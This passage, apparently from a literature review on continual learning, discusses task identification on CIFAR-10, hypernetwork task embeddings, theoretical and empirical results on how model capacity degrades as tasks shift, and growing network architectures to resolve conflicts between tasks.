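The only other benchmark, the ten classes of CIFAR-10, also had five tasks. Accuracy was 77.7% with a task label but 54.4% when the system had to identify the task from the average brightness and spread of a batch of images, because these statistics hardly differ between tasks. Using a signal based on the gradient of the loss instead raised accuracy to 77.0%, but computing that gradient requires labelled examples at test time. The paper lists longer task sequences as future work.

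*Exploiting Task Relationships in Continual Learning via Transferability-Aware Task Embeddings* (2025) trains one hypernetwork on tasks in sequence and guides each new task's embedding with an estimate of how well earlier tasks transfer to that task. This is a more useful direction for saving memory, because a shared hypernetwork can save the most when tasks are related.

### Capacity when tasks keep changing

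Chakraborty and Raghavan (2025), in *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning*, study networks that keep a fixed architecture and train all their weights. They define capacity by the lowest loss a network can reach on the tasks so far, so a higher value means a worse network. They prove that if each new task differs from the last by at least some fixed amount, however small, the changes in this value add up without limit. For example, changes of at least 0.01 per task add up to at least 1 after 100 tasks.

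The proof assumes that changes in the weights and the data always change the loss by at least a minimum amount. This rules out a network that has reached a flat minimum for all its tasks, as a successful continual learner would. The theorem therefore describes what happens once tasks are in lasting conflict, but doesn't show that such conflict is unavoidable.

Chakraborty and Raghavan trained a small network on 20 sine-wave prediction tasks in turn, with replay of old tasks. The loss rose faster when the shifts between tasks were larger. A penalty on the weights slowed the rise but did not stop it for the largest shift. They also trained language models with 8 million and 134 million weights on Wikipedia, code, scientific papers and books in turn. Loss on separate web text generally rose as training moved to new collections, even when 20% of the training data came from earlier ones. The larger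 model had a lower loss throughout, but four collections are too few to show whether the loss grows without limit.

Adding capacity could prevent this. *The Effect of Architecture During Continual Learning* (Hahn and Raghavan, 2026) describes the problem much as Knoblauch and colleagues do, with a region of acceptable solutions for each task. The more the tasks differ, the less these regions overlap, until no single set of weights works for all of them. In the one-weight example, the overlap disappears if the acceptable loss falls from 4 to 1, because task A then needs w between 3 and 5 and task B needs w between −1 and 1. No training algorithm can then satisfy both tasks with one weight, but adding a second weight makes it possible.

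Hahn and Raghavan's method searches for a better number of neurons when a new task arrives. The old weight matrices then no longer fit the new layers, so the method uses small additional matrices to carry over what the network has learned. They report results up to 100 times better than with a fixed architecture on regression and classification tasks. Unlike a progressive network, the method does not freeze anything. Its objective sums the loss on all tasks so far, so it needs data from the old ones.

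The argument explains why a network might have to grow when its tasks conflict, but it does not predict how fast the network would grow. It would hold equally well whether every new task needed more neurons or only one in ten did.
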